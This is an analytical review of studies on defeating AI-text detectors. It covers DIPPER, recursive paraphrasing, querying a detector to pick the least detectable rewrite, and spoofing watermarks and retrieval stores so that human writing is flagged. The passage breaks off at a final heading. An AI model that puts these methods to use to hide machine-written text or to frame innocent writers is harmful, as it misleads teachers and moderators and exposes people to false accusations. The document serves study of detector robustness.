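# Paraphrasing attacks on AI text detectors: Sadasivan et al., Krishna et al.'s DIPPER, and later tests

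## How do AI text detectors work, and why might rewording defeat them?

AI text detectors are programs that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Rewording AI-written text with a second model, which researchers call a paraphrasing attack, often prevents detection. Two papers first released in March 2023 reported this. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) repeatedly reworded watermarked texts, which cut the share that a detector caught from 99.3% to 9.7%. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) used their own paraphrasing model, DIPPER, to cut another detector's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%.

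A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picking one, and repeating the process. The resulting text can read like human prose, but these choices leave statistical traces in it that most detectors rely on. A detector reduces a passage to a single score and flags the passage if the score crosses a threshold. Schools, online platforms and employers already act on these flags in academic integrity checks, content moderation and hiring.

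The traces that detectors look for are in the wording. The same meaning can be worded in many ways, so someone who changes enough of the words can in principle remove the traces and keep the message. How much they have to change depends on what the detector measures.

### Zero-shot detectors

A zero-shot detector uses a language model's probabilities for the text and needs no training on labelled examples. The simplest version averages the log probability of the tokens and flags passages with a high average, because models tend to write in words that they rate as likely. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, found a sharper signal by comparing a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. Their method blanks out about 15% of the words, two at a time, and lets a gap-filling model called T5 supply replacements. It does this up to 100 times and then computes

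d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

where x is the passage, x̃ stands for the altered copies, and p is the probability under the model suspected of writing it. A passage that came from the model tends to lie near a local peak of p. Small edits move it downhill, so d comes out clearly positive. With human writing a small edit may raise the probability or lower it, and d tends towards zero. (Mitchell and colleagues also divide d by the spread among the copies, which helps a little.) A successor method, *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), dispenses with repeated scoring of altered copies by looking at the probability of each token given the ones before it.

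DetectGPT's premise suggests why rewording might defeat it. If a light edit moves an AI passage off a peak in the model's probability, a thorough rewording should move it much further, to a point where another edit could raise or lower the probability, much as with human text.

Light edits may not be enough to defeat a detector. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced nearly a quarter of the text with words chosen by T5, DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human text, so 0.5 is chance. But Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, swapped about a fifth of the words for synonyms and cut the share of AI texts that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%, at a threshold that flags 1% of human texts. Binoculars is a zero-shot detector that compares the probabilities of two models. Shill and Nandi argue that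 AI text consists largely of high-probability words, so less likely synonyms shift its score sharply. That would also explain some of the difference between the two results, since T5 fills gaps with words that are themselves likely, though the studies also used different detectors and measures.

### Trained detectors

Developers build a trained detector by fitting a classifier to labelled examples of human and AI text. They usually start with an existing language model, such as RoBERTa, and adjust it until it can tell the two kinds of text apart. OpenAI built one this way using millions of samples of GPT-2 output. The classifier learns whatever patterns of vocabulary and style separate the examples, rather than cues chosen by its developers.

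Trained classifiers do exceptionally well when the text closely resembles their training data, according to *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026), but they can do badly on other kinds of text. Mitchell and colleagues found that trained detectors were about level with DetectGPT on English news, well behind it on English scientific writing, and useless on German.

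A paraphraser exploits the same weakness. It writes in its own style, so its output may not resemble the AI examples or anything else in the classifier's training data. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes the early trained detectors as often sensitive to paraphrasing by a language model. Swapping single words affects them less because the overall style survives. In Shill and Nandi's synonym test, the AUROC of two trained detectors fell by less than 0.03, but the share of AI texts they caught dropped from 24% to 16% and from 23% to 17%, which is notable given the low starting rates.

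Sadasivan and colleagues also found that trained detectors withstood their attacks better than the other kinds they tested. They suspect that these detectors may have been trained on the same human-written articles the experiment used for comparison, which would make them look more robust than they are.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model adds to its word choices so that its text can be recognised later. The company running the model has to cooperate. The best-known scheme comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, published in January 2023, two months before the paraphrasing papers.

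Before the model picks a token, the watermarking software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The software then adds a fixed bonus to the model's scores for the green tokens. This tips the choice towards green when many words would fit, but makes almost no difference when one word is nearly certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", so highly predictable text is hard to watermark. The lists change at every step, so a reader doesn't notice the pattern. Anyone who knows the seeding rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without running the model.

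The test is a standard one:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones, and γ the green share of the vocabulary. The result is how many standard deviations G is from its expected value for unmarked text.

If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of unmarked text contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. For one setting of the bonus, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that marked text should average at least 142. A count of 142 gives z = (142 − 100)/7.07 = 5.9, which is above their threshold of 4. If rewording removed half of the surplus of 42 (an assumption for illustration, not a measurement), the count would drop to 121 and z to about 3.0, so the detector would miss the watermark.

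Small changes to this example alter the outcome:

- **A stronger mark.** The average count that Kirchenbauer and colleagues observed was 159.5, well above the calculated minimum. That gives a z of 8.4, and halving the surplus leaves 4.2, just enough to flag the text.
- **A longer text.** The surplus grows in step with length, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. At 800 tokens and the same green share of 71%, z starts at 11.9 and is still 5.9 after the halving.
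- **A looser threshold.** A z of 4 corresponds to flagging about 3 in 100,000 human texts. Flagging 1% puts the threshold near 2.3, and the text with 121 green tokens would not get through.

Rewording shrinks the surplus of green words because a replacement chosen without knowledge of the lists is green only half the time. Each list also depends on the token before it, so replacing one word changes the list for the next.

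Scattered edits are nonetheless a poor way to remove the watermark. For a strict version of the scheme, which never uses red tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that the z-score would still be 6.3 if an attacker who knew the lists altered 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way possible. They also tested replacing tokens with T5's suggestions. Replacing 10% of the tokens lowered the AUROC by just 0.01. Replacing 30% weakened the watermark far more, but roughly tripled the text's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds the wording. A paraphraser can keep the text fluent while recasting whole sentences, which leaves far fewer of the original word pairs in place.

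There is a fourth kind, retrieval-based detection, which checks whether a text closely matches something in a provider's store of past outputs.

### Detection rates and false accusations

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags as AI-generated, and its detection rate is the share of AI-generated texts it flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a text raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Studies in this area usually set the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of human texts.

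AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors but can mislead about how well they work in practice. If 95 of 100 human texts score below every AI text and the other five score above every AI text, the AUROC is 0.95. But a threshold that flags only one of the 100 human texts has to be above four of those five, and therefore above every AI text, so the detector catches no AI text at all. Detection at a strict threshold depends on the few human texts that look most like AI output, and AUROC gives them no special weight.

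Real detectors show the same gap between AUROC and detection at a low false positive rate. On unaltered text, Shill and Nandi measured an AUROC of 0.874 for RADAR, a trained detector, and 0.854 for Binoculars. But at a 1% false positive rate, RADAR caught 24% of the AI texts and Binoculars caught 74%. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) reports a detector that had an AUROC of 0.89 on one task but caught less than 20% of the AI texts.

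Krishna and colleagues fix the false positive rate at 1% because a detector must almost never flag human writing as AI-generated, and they say even 1% is "likely too high in practice". A university that ran 10,000 honest essays through such a detector would falsely accuse about 100 students. With a watermark threshold of z = 4, the expected number is in theory below one, which is a large part of the appeal of watermarks.

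### What a successful attack requires

If an attacker asks a watermarked model to reword its own output, the new text is also watermarked, because the software biases the new word choices as it did the old ones. Krishna and colleagues therefore require the paraphraser to be a different model from the one that applied the watermark, and to add no detectable mark of its own.

The rule also tends to hold for detectors that look at probabilities, though less strictly. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, had four models reword their own texts under a neutral instruction to preserve the meaning. Detection rates fell modestly, from 91% to 78% for Fast-DetectGPT and from 94% to 83% for Binoculars. The drops may be modest partly because the models changed their own writing much less than they changed human writing under the same instruction.

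An attacker who has a second model with no watermark could simply write the text with that one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with an equally strong model would have no use for the watermarked one, but their analysis assumes that the freely available models are much weaker. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that the watermarked model may be more capable, or specially tuned for the task, so the attacker benefits from using it for the content and a less detectable model only for the rewording. This makes sense if rewording is easier than writing, and there is some evidence that it is. In early experiments by Krishna and colleagues, DIPPER, with 11 billion parameters, paraphrased about as well as a version of GPT-3.5 with 175 billion. If the two models write equally well, the attacker has little reason to paraphrase watermarked text, and the watermark offers little protection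 because the attacker can use the other model instead.

A paraphrase must also preserve the original meaning, because gibberish or a different essay can beat a detector but is useless to someone who wanted the original. Krishna and colleagues measure how well meaning is preserved with P-SP, a model that scores how similar two passages are in meaning. They count the meaning as approximately preserved when a paraphrase scores above 0.76, the average for pairs of human translations of the same paragraph. Random pairs of paragraphs from the same book average 0.09. A similarity score could still miss a wrong date or a dropped "not", and both groups also had people rate samples of their paraphrases.

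## How far did paraphrasing cut detection in the two 2023 studies?

The detection rates below come from tests of the detectors of the time on text from models that are now several generations old. Krishna and colleagues, who presented their paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, used GPT2-XL, OPT-13B (an open model from Meta) and text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. Sadasivan and colleagues used GPT-2 and OPT models, and added Llama 2 in a later version. They published the final paper in a journal in 2025, under a longer title that includes the phrase "stress testing".

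### How DIPPER learned to paraphrase

Earlier paraphrasers mostly worked on one sentence at a time. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 25 papers from 2018 to 2022 and found only three that mentioned paraphrasing more than one sentence. None of the systems used the surrounding text. A tool that works this way can't merge two sentences, move a point from the end of a paragraph to the beginning, or replace "Churchill" with "he" based on the sentence before.

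To learn to rewrite paragraphs, a model needs many pairs of paragraphs that mean the same thing in different words. The PAR3 dataset provides these pairs by matching several English translations of the same foreign novels, paragraph by paragraph. For example, two translators of Diderot's *The Nun* describe the same events but choose different words and sometimes divide the sentences differently.

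For each training example, the researchers matched sentences between two translations of the same text and picked a short run of them. They shuffled the sentences in one version and trained the model to produce the other version from it, with the surrounding text as context. This gave 6.3 million pairs. They started with a model from the T5 family and trained it for between 6 and 12 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips.

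DIPPER has two controls, one for how much of the vocabulary it changes and one for how much it reorders the content. The researchers measured both quantities for every training pair and gave the model the values along with the text, so it learned how much change each value represents. A word-change setting of 20 alters roughly 20% of the words. Varying the controls shows how detection falls as the rewording gets heavier. An attacker could also use them to change a text just enough to get past a detector.

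### One paraphrase per text

Krishna and colleagues had each model write 300-token passages for two tasks, with about 3,000 prompts in each. One task was to continue a two-sentence opening from Wikipedia, and the other was to answer "how" and "why" questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. DIPPER reworded each passage once. The researchers then trimmed the original, the paraphrase and a human-written text for the same prompt to equal length, and used the human texts to set each detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

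These are the detection rates on the Wikipedia task, in percent:

| Text | Watermark | DetectGPT | OpenAI classifier | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, original | 100.0 | 70.3 | 21.6 | 13.9 |
| Word change 20 | 97.1 | 28.7 | 19.2 | 9.1 |
| Word change 40 | 85.8 | 15.4 | 17.8 | 7.3 |
| Word change 60 | 68.9 | 8.7 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Word change 60, reordering 60 | 57.2 | 4.6 | 14.8 | 1.2 |
| OPT-13B, original | 99.9 | 14.3 | 11.3 | 8.7 |
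| Word change 60, reordering 60 | 52.8 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5, original | not tested | 0 to 2 | 30.0 | 7.1 |
| Word change 60, reordering 60 | not tested | 0 | 15.6 | 1.8 |

DetectGPT lost most of its detection power at DIPPER's lightest setting, which changed only about a fifth of the words. Watermark detection barely declined at that setting, and it still caught more than half of the texts at the heaviest one. Krishna and colleagues conclude that watermarking was the most resilient of the detectors they attacked.

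The paper's most quoted result, the fall in DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%, comes from text written by GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019. This was DetectGPT's best case on this task. Before any paraphrasing, DetectGPT caught only 14.3% of text from OPT-13B and essentially none from GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 rate is 0% in one table's caption and 2.0% in an appendix table, while random guessing would catch 1%.

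To show any effect on GPT-3.5 text, the researchers loosened DetectGPT's threshold until it flagged 20% of human texts. It then caught 26.5% of the original AI texts, hardly better than guessing, and 4.5% of those DIPPER had reworded most heavily, far below the rate for human writing. DetectGPT also flagged paraphrased OPT-13B texts less often than human ones, at 0.3% against 1%.

Paraphrasing affected trained detectors less consistently. OpenAI's classifier, a web tool released in January 2023 and withdrawn that July because of its low accuracy, caught 40.5% of the original GPT-3.5 answers on the question-answering task. After paraphrasing, it caught 43.1% at word-change settings of 20 and 40, and 38.1% at the heaviest setting. Its detection rate on GPT2-XL answers fell much further, from 59.2% to 32.7%. Krishna and colleagues write that paraphrasing significantly lowered accuracy across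 models, detectors and tasks, but the GPT-3.5 result is an exception.

Krishna et al. report one exception, RankGen, a model built to judge whether a passage is a good continuation of a prompt. Used as a detector, it flagged the paraphrases more often than the originals. For GPT2-XL text at the heaviest paraphrasing setting, the rates were 28.5% and 13.5%. They attribute this to DIPPER's paraphrases fitting the prompt less well. RankGen was a poor detector overall, but the result suggests that rewording can itself leave detectable traces.

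It is also debatable whether these detectors failed, since DetectGPT and the watermark each test whether a particular model wrote a text, and DIPPER wrote the paraphrase. A detector for GPT2-XL is, in a sense, right not to flag text written by DIPPER. Krishna and colleagues raise this objection and grant that it has merit. They reply that detectors tied to one model were the only ones that worked well, so those detectors have to work on edited text to be useful. That seems reasonable for a teacher or a moderator, who wants to know whether AI produced the content and doesn't much care which model chose the final wording.

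### Paraphrasing the paraphrase

Sadasivan and colleagues measured how much further detection falls when an attacker paraphrases the text repeatedly, using the output of each round as the input for the next. They call this recursive paraphrasing. Their main watermark test used 1,000 AI-written and 1,000 human-written news passages of about 300 tokens, with up to five rounds of paraphrasing.

With OPT-13B as the watermarked model, the detector caught 99.8% of the original passages, 80.7% after one round of DIPPER, and fewer than 20% after five rounds. The one-round figure is fairly close to the other study's results for watermarked OPT-13B text, where the detection rate was 84.8% with DIPPER's word-change setting at 40 and 63.7% at 60. The two studies used different kinds of text, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but both found that a watermark usually remains detectable after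 a single paraphrase.

A simple calculation shows why repeated paraphrasing is so effective. Take a watermarked passage of 300 tokens with the same green share as in the earlier example, 71%, which gives a z-score of 7.3. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of paraphrasing removes two-fifths of the remaining surplus of green tokens. The z-score then falls to 4.4, 2.6, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.6 over five rounds. With the threshold near 2.3, the detector still catches the passage after two rounds but misses it after the third. Real passages vary around such an average, so some escape after one round and a few are still caught after five.

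The attack is stronger if the attacker can consult the detector. Sadasivan and colleagues also tested an attacker who produces several paraphrases and keeps the one the detector rates as most human. Against a watermark on the smaller OPT-1.3B, this cut detection from 99.8% to 4.0%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the five-round result, because the model and the attacker's access to the detector both differ. Krishna and colleagues didn't test this attack, saying that access to the detector may be a strong assumption. That is true for a watermark whose owner keeps the detector private, but not for a detector that anyone can use on a public website.

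Sadasivan and colleagues tested zero-shot and trained detectors on GPT-2 Medium text reworded by a small T5-based paraphraser instead of DIPPER. DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.598, not far above chance. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, which predates the web classifier in the other study, held up much better. Its detection rate fell from 100% to 92%, or to 80% when the attacker could query it ten times.

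The ten queries helped the attacker surprisingly little. If 8% of single attempts escape detection and the ten attempts on each passage were independent, detection would have dropped to about 43%. It dropped only to 80%, which suggests that some passages are easy to disguise while most stay detectable however often the attacker tries.

This detector had an easier test than the watermark, though. Its AI training examples and the test passages both came from GPT-2 models, and the paraphraser was weak, while the watermark faced five rounds of a far larger paraphraser. These results therefore don't show that trained detectors in general withstand paraphrasing better than watermarks. In the other study, the watermark easily beat the trained detectors on every text where both were tried.

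### Conflicting figures in the Sadasivan paper

The introduction to Sadasivan and colleagues' paper gives different figures for the results than the body does, and later writers may quote either.

| Result after the attack | Introduction | Body | Conditions for the body's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark detection rate | 9.7% (from 99.3%) | below 20% (from 99.8%) | OPT-13B, five rounds of DIPPER |
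| DetectGPT's AUROC | 0.252 | 0.598 (from 0.965) | GPT-2 Medium, small T5 paraphraser |
| RoBERTa detection rate | 60% | 92%, or 80% | GPT-2 Medium, small T5 paraphraser; 80% is with ten queries |
| Paraphrases rated 4 or 5 for content | 77% | 70% | DIPPER, 20 source passages |

The watermark figures may be compatible, since 9.7% is below 20%, but the starting rates don't match. The two DetectGPT values are a bigger problem because they describe different outcomes. At an AUROC of 0.598, the detector barely distinguishes reworded AI text from human text. At 0.252, it separates them moderately well but tends to score the human text as more likely to be AI-written. Someone who knew a paraphraser had been used could reverse the verdicts and get an AUROC of 0.748.

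That second outcome is possible, since DetectGPT also flagged DIPPER's paraphrases less often than human writing. The introduction's numbers could come from a stronger attack or a different set of experiments. The figures in the body are safer to cite because they come with a named model, paraphraser and number of attempts. They also show a smaller drop in detection for every detector. For the RoBERTa detector, the difference changes the conclusion, because still catching 92% of reworded texts means it withstood the attack, while catching only 60% means paraphrasing badly weakened it.

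### Did the meaning survive?

After a single round of DIPPER, paraphrases score very well on automatic measures of similarity to the source. On the Wikipedia task at the heaviest setting, Krishna and colleagues report that 94.3% of the GPT2-XL paraphrases and 88.4% of the GPT-3.5 ones passed their similarity threshold. That threshold is the average similarity between pairs of human translations, so many of those pairs would fail it. DIPPER's paraphrases are usually closer to their source than one human translation is to another. Whether that is close enough depends on the use, since a translator of a novel has more freedom than a student rewording a chemistry answer.

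The researchers also hired three English teachers and editors to rate 60 paraphrases on a five-point scale. A 5 meant approximately equivalent, a 4 meant that most of the information survived but some minor factual details differed, and a 3 meant significant differences. This is how the ratings fell as DIPPER changed more words:

| Word-change setting | Rated 5 | Rated 4 | Rated 3 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
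| 20 | 63.3% | 31.7% | 5.0% |
| 40 | 45.0% | 33.3% | 21.7% |
| 60 | 28.3% | 41.7% | 30.0% |

Overall, 81.1% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and the paper presents this as confirmation that DIPPER preserves meaning. But ratings were lower at higher settings. At 60, fewer than three in ten were a 5, and three in ten reported significant differences or worse. Raters commented that DIPPER had changed invented proper names, such as the moves "Homing Attack" and "Slide Attack", and had left out content.

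None of the 60 paraphrases that people rated used reordering. The headline detection rates, 4.6% for DetectGPT and 57.2% for the watermark, come from a setting that combined heavy word change with heavy reordering, and nobody rated its output. The closest setting with human ratings is a word change of 60 alone, where DetectGPT caught 8.7% of texts and the watermark detector caught 68.9%. These are the figures to use for an attack whose effect on meaning people have judged. The difference is trivial for DetectGPT but not for the watermark detector, which still caught most texts at a setting where three ratings in ten found the meaning significantly altered.

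Repeated paraphrasing should make this worse, because each round works only from the previous round's output. If one round drops a qualification or changes a name, later rounds can't restore it, and they can add new errors. Krishna and colleagues dismiss repeated paraphrasing in a footnote, warning that it will lead to "excessive semantic drift", but they give no measurements.

Sadasivan and colleagues' measurements are more favourable. Crowd workers gave 70% of the DIPPER paraphrases a 4 or 5 for how well they preserved the content. But the paraphrases came from only 20 source passages, with three raters for each. If some passages are easier to paraphrase than others, the uncertainty is close to that of a sample of 20, about 20 percentage points in either direction. In the other study, DIPPER also received 4s and 5s 70% of the time after one round at its heaviest word-change setting. The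 two groups used different raters, texts and instructions, so the match is not evidence that further rounds preserve content equally well.

Sadasivan and colleagues also check quality with perplexity and with accuracy on question-answering tests. Perplexity measures fluency, and a fluent paraphrase can still be wrong. Question answering is a more relevant test, since a passage that has lost its facts is a poor source of answers. From these results and the crowd ratings, they conclude that recursive paraphrasing "only slightly degrades text quality in many cases". The qualification "in many cases" is important because, even if the crowd ratings are taken at face value, 30% of the paraphrases scored 3 or lower for content, and an attacker who doesn't check the result won't know which ones.

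The footnote's warning therefore looks too strong as a general rule, but there are too few ratings to show that five rounds are safe. An attacker could avoid much of the damage by reading the output and repairing the errors, but would then be doing some of the work that the AI was supposed to save. Neither study measured how much work that would take.

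## Can stored outputs reveal paraphrased text, and does theory rule out reliable detection?

A useful paraphrase keeps the content of its source, so a provider can search its stored outputs for one that matches a suspect text. Krishna and colleagues proposed this retrieval-based detection in the paper that introduced DIPPER, as a proof of concept for model providers to build on.

### How the search works

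The provider saves everything its model writes. When someone submits a text, the software compares it with each stored output and flags it if the highest similarity score exceeds a threshold. An unaltered output scores 1 because it matches its stored copy. A paraphrase scores lower, so lowering the threshold catches more paraphrases but also flags more human writing that resembles an output.

Krishna and colleagues tried two ways of finding the best match. P-SP, the model they also used to check their paraphrases, turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists. BM25, a standard search formula, looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. Once BM25 has found the closest output, the software scores the match by how much the words of the two texts overlap.

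These are the detection rates for DIPPER's heaviest paraphrases on the question-answering task, in percent:

| Method | Store | GPT2-XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 3,000 outputs of the same model | 97.8 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
| P-SP | 3,000 outputs of the same model | 87.7 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| BM25 | 9,000 outputs of all three models | 95.2 | 94.4 | 96.0 |
| P-SP | 9,000 outputs of all three models | 75.4 | 76.4 | 84.6 |
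| BM25 | 3,000 outputs plus 43,000 shared chatbot replies | 97.5 | 97.3 | 95.5 |
| Best other detector | none | 55.8 | 51.4 | 38.1 |

Matching by words worked better than matching by meaning in every case, probably because the human texts used to set the threshold answered the same questions as the models. Those texts were close in meaning to the stored answers, so a high score on P-SP, the measure of similarity in meaning, was weak evidence of copying. Specific words separate the texts better, and even DIPPER's heaviest setting leaves many of them unchanged.

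Krishna and colleagues expect the retrieval defence to withstand paraphrasing because paraphrasing preserves meaning, but the better version, BM25, relies on words that the paraphraser left unchanged. An attacker who replaced more of those words would probably make BM25 less effective.

### Larger stores and shorter texts

A popular service produces far more than 3,000 outputs, and a bigger store contains more chance matches for human writing. Krishna and colleagues tested this with two collections of 15 million passages each, written by T5 models trained on Project Gutenberg books and on Wikipedia. As the store grew from 1 million to 15 million passages, BM25's detection rate for paraphrases fell from 98.3% to 97.3% on the Gutenberg text and from 90.0% to 80.4% on the Wikipedia text.

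The search also needs a reasonably long text. With 2 million stored passages, it detected fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 tokens. The detection rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens, so an essay is long enough but many social media posts are not.

Krishna and colleagues estimate that the method could work at the scale of ChatGPT. They assume 500 tokens of output for each of the 2 billion visits ChatGPT received per month in 2023. That comes to a trillion tokens a month, or about 5 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard disk. One search of 15 million passages took a second on a 14-core processor, so they expect a search of 2 billion to take about 130 seconds, and much less on a provider's own hardware.

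The storage and speed estimates are plausible, but accuracy is harder to extrapolate. A store of 2 billion outputs would be 133 times the size of the largest one tested. If detection on Wikipedia text kept falling by 9.6 points for every fifteenfold increase, it would be about 63% at that size, while the Gutenberg rate would still be above 95%. The actual rates could be higher or lower.

Krishna and colleagues are optimistic because long texts rarely coincide by chance and better search methods exist. They also suggest letting a teacher search only the outputs from the weeks when an assignment was open, which would greatly shrink the store. They note that Google already searches more than 100 billion pages. Unlike a web search engine, though, a detector also has to recognise when a good match is a coincidence.

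### Objections to a central store

A store covers only one provider. A teacher who suspects AI use would have to query every major company, and every extra check would raise the chance of a false positive. If five independent services each flagged 1% of human texts, together they would flag almost 5%. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge the limitation but don't offer a solution.

A store also doesn't cover open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers without sending the output to anyone. Krishna and colleagues reply that most major providers keep their models closed and that watermarking has the same gap, since users of an open model can generate text without the watermark. The first point is strong only if closed models are much better than open ones. The second is a fair comparison, but a store would still miss text that people generate privately with open models.

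Privacy is a more serious problem. Outputs often repeat private details from a user's request, and someone who can query the stored outputs could test guesses about what they contain. Krishna and colleagues propose giving only yes-or-no answers, limiting the number of queries, removing personal details, and restricting access to trusted users such as teachers. These measures would reduce the risk, but restricting access would also stop most people from checking a text, including a student who wants to contest an accusation.

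Users might also erase the evidence by asking a provider to delete their data, as European privacy law allows in some cases. Krishna and colleagues believe that AI detection could justify a temporary exception. They note that OpenAI kept deleted chats for 30 days to monitor abuse, so detection could use records that already exist. But a 30-day record would miss an essay written two months before its deadline.

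Another kind of error occurs when a model recites human writing from its training data, such as the Gettysburg Address. The provider stores the recited text with the model's other outputs, so a later search flags the original as AI-generated. Krishna and colleagues suggest that providers also search the training data and treat a text found in both places as probably human-written.

Governments have since pushed providers to make AI text recognisable through labels and marks, neither of which requires a provider to keep a searchable record of its text. The EU made labels for AI-generated content mandatory in August 2026, according to Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026). That month, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its Claude models.

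### Recursive paraphrasing against the search

Sadasivan and colleagues tested the search against recursive paraphrasing, using a store of news passages written by OPT-1.3B. After one round of DIPPER, the search caught almost all of the 1,000 AI passages. After five rounds it caught about 60%. When the attacker could pick the round with the lowest detection score, the figure fell to nearly 50%. The small store should have made the search easier, since few passages would match by chance, so these results are worse for the defence.

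If five rounds of paraphrasing turned the passages that escaped the search into different articles, the search was right not to match them and the attack failed. Sadasivan and colleagues' human ratings can't settle this, because they cover 20 other passages, written by a different model. The share rated 4 or 5 for content was 70% after the first round and 61% after the fifth. It fluctuated in between, which is unsurprising with fewer than 60 ratings in most rounds. The share rated 2, meaning most of the information was gone, rose from zero to 17.5%.

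One of the paper's examples of DIPPER's output shows how this happens. The source text describes a Welsh charity that helps people leaving prison find housing, and it gives figures for 2014–15. By the second round of paraphrasing, the year has become 2015–16 and a sentence about a change in housing law is missing. In another example, paraphrased by Llama 2, the Irish under-19 women's football team becomes the Northern Irish team in the third round, and its wins over Bulgaria and Greece become wins over Spain and Scotland.

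The search still works when paraphrasing loses some content. After one round, raters gave 30% of the paraphrases a 3, for significant differences, yet in the other experiment the search still caught nearly all the passages at that stage. The passages that escaped after five rounds may have changed much more in content, or they may have kept their content and lost the shared words. Rating those passages would settle the question, but neither group did so.

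### Planting false evidence

Storing outputs can also cause an innocent writer's work to be flagged. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a teacher who asks a model to paraphrase a student's essay. The provider saves the paraphrase, so when someone later submits the original essay, the search finds a close match and flags it. This worked every time in their experiments. They call it spoofing, which means deliberately making human writing look AI-generated.

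The defences that Krishna and colleagues suggest, such as limiting queries to the detector, don't prevent this, because the attacker only needs to use the model as an ordinary customer. A student who asks a model to polish an essay could cause the same false match by accident. Storing each user's request alongside the output might help, since the record would show that the essay came from the user. But a cheat could exploit that by pasting in text from another model and asking for a rewrite.

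Spoofing also works against other detectors, but it usually takes more effort. To imitate a watermark, Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model a million times to learn which words it favoured after each of 181 common words. A person could then write text that the detector classified as watermarked, though the researchers' sample passage is stilted and repetitive.

To test zero-shot and trained detectors, Sadasivan et al. took the human passage that looked most like AI writing and placed it in front of other human passages. With the threshold set to catch 90% of AI texts, DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector still flagged no human text.

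### The total variation bound

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the probability distributions of human and AI writing. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. It ranges from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they don't overlap at all.

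The texts that a detector flags are one such set. Its probability under AI writing is the detection rate, and its probability under human writing is the false positive rate. The gap between them can't exceed TV, so

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. The best curve this inequality allows starts at a height of TV and rises in a straight line until it reaches 1. The area it misses is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting that triangle from 1 gives the theorem:

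AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.5, the limit on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If TV is 0.2, it is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a strict threshold with a 1% false positive rate, no detector could catch more than 51% of AI texts in the first case or 21% in the second. Catching 90% would require a TV of at least 0.89.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) expresses the same limit as an error rate. When human and AI texts are equally common, the best possible detector misclassifies an average of (1 − TV)/2 of texts, which is 25% at a TV of 0.5 and 40% at 0.2. Better software can approach this limit but can't go below it with the same evidence.

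Human writing also has no single distribution, as Schnell points out, and TV may be much smaller for some writers than for others. If a model's text closely resembles the writing of a particular group of people, a detector must either miss much of the model's text or often flag that group's writing as AI-generated. Schnell cites a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers.

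### Do better models bring TV down?

The theorem is proved, but it doesn't establish how large TV is. The pessimistic conclusion also depends on the assumption that more advanced models write more like people and so lower TV. Sadasivan and colleagues call this assumption intuitive but acknowledge that it is very hard to check, because there are far too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each.

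In one experiment, Sadasivan et al. generated three-token sequences from an artificial language whose probabilities they knew, then trained small neural networks of increasing size to imitate the language. The larger networks had a lower total variation distance (TV) from it. In a second experiment, they compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text it had learned from. To make the calculation manageable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and recorded only which group each token belonged to. The estimated TV fell as the models grew.

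Both experiments show that a larger model imitates its training data better, which is what it was trained to do. Today's chatbots are trained further to be helpful, which can give them a recognisable style, so a more capable model does not necessarily sound more human. The five-group method also discards most of the differences between texts, so it can miss much of the true TV, and the part it misses may not shrink as the measured part does.

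A working detector also sets a minimum for TV, which must be at least the detection rate minus the false positive rate. In Shill and Nandi's 2026 test, Binoculars had a 74% detection rate on unaltered texts, which puts TV for those texts at about 0.73 or more. At that TV, the theorem's upper limit on AUROC is at least 0.96. TV could still fall as models improve, but for those texts it had not yet fallen far enough to make detection hopeless.

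The theorem applies equally to paraphrased text, so an attacker could train a paraphraser to imitate a particular group of people and lower TV without waiting for better models.

### Does a search escape the theorem?

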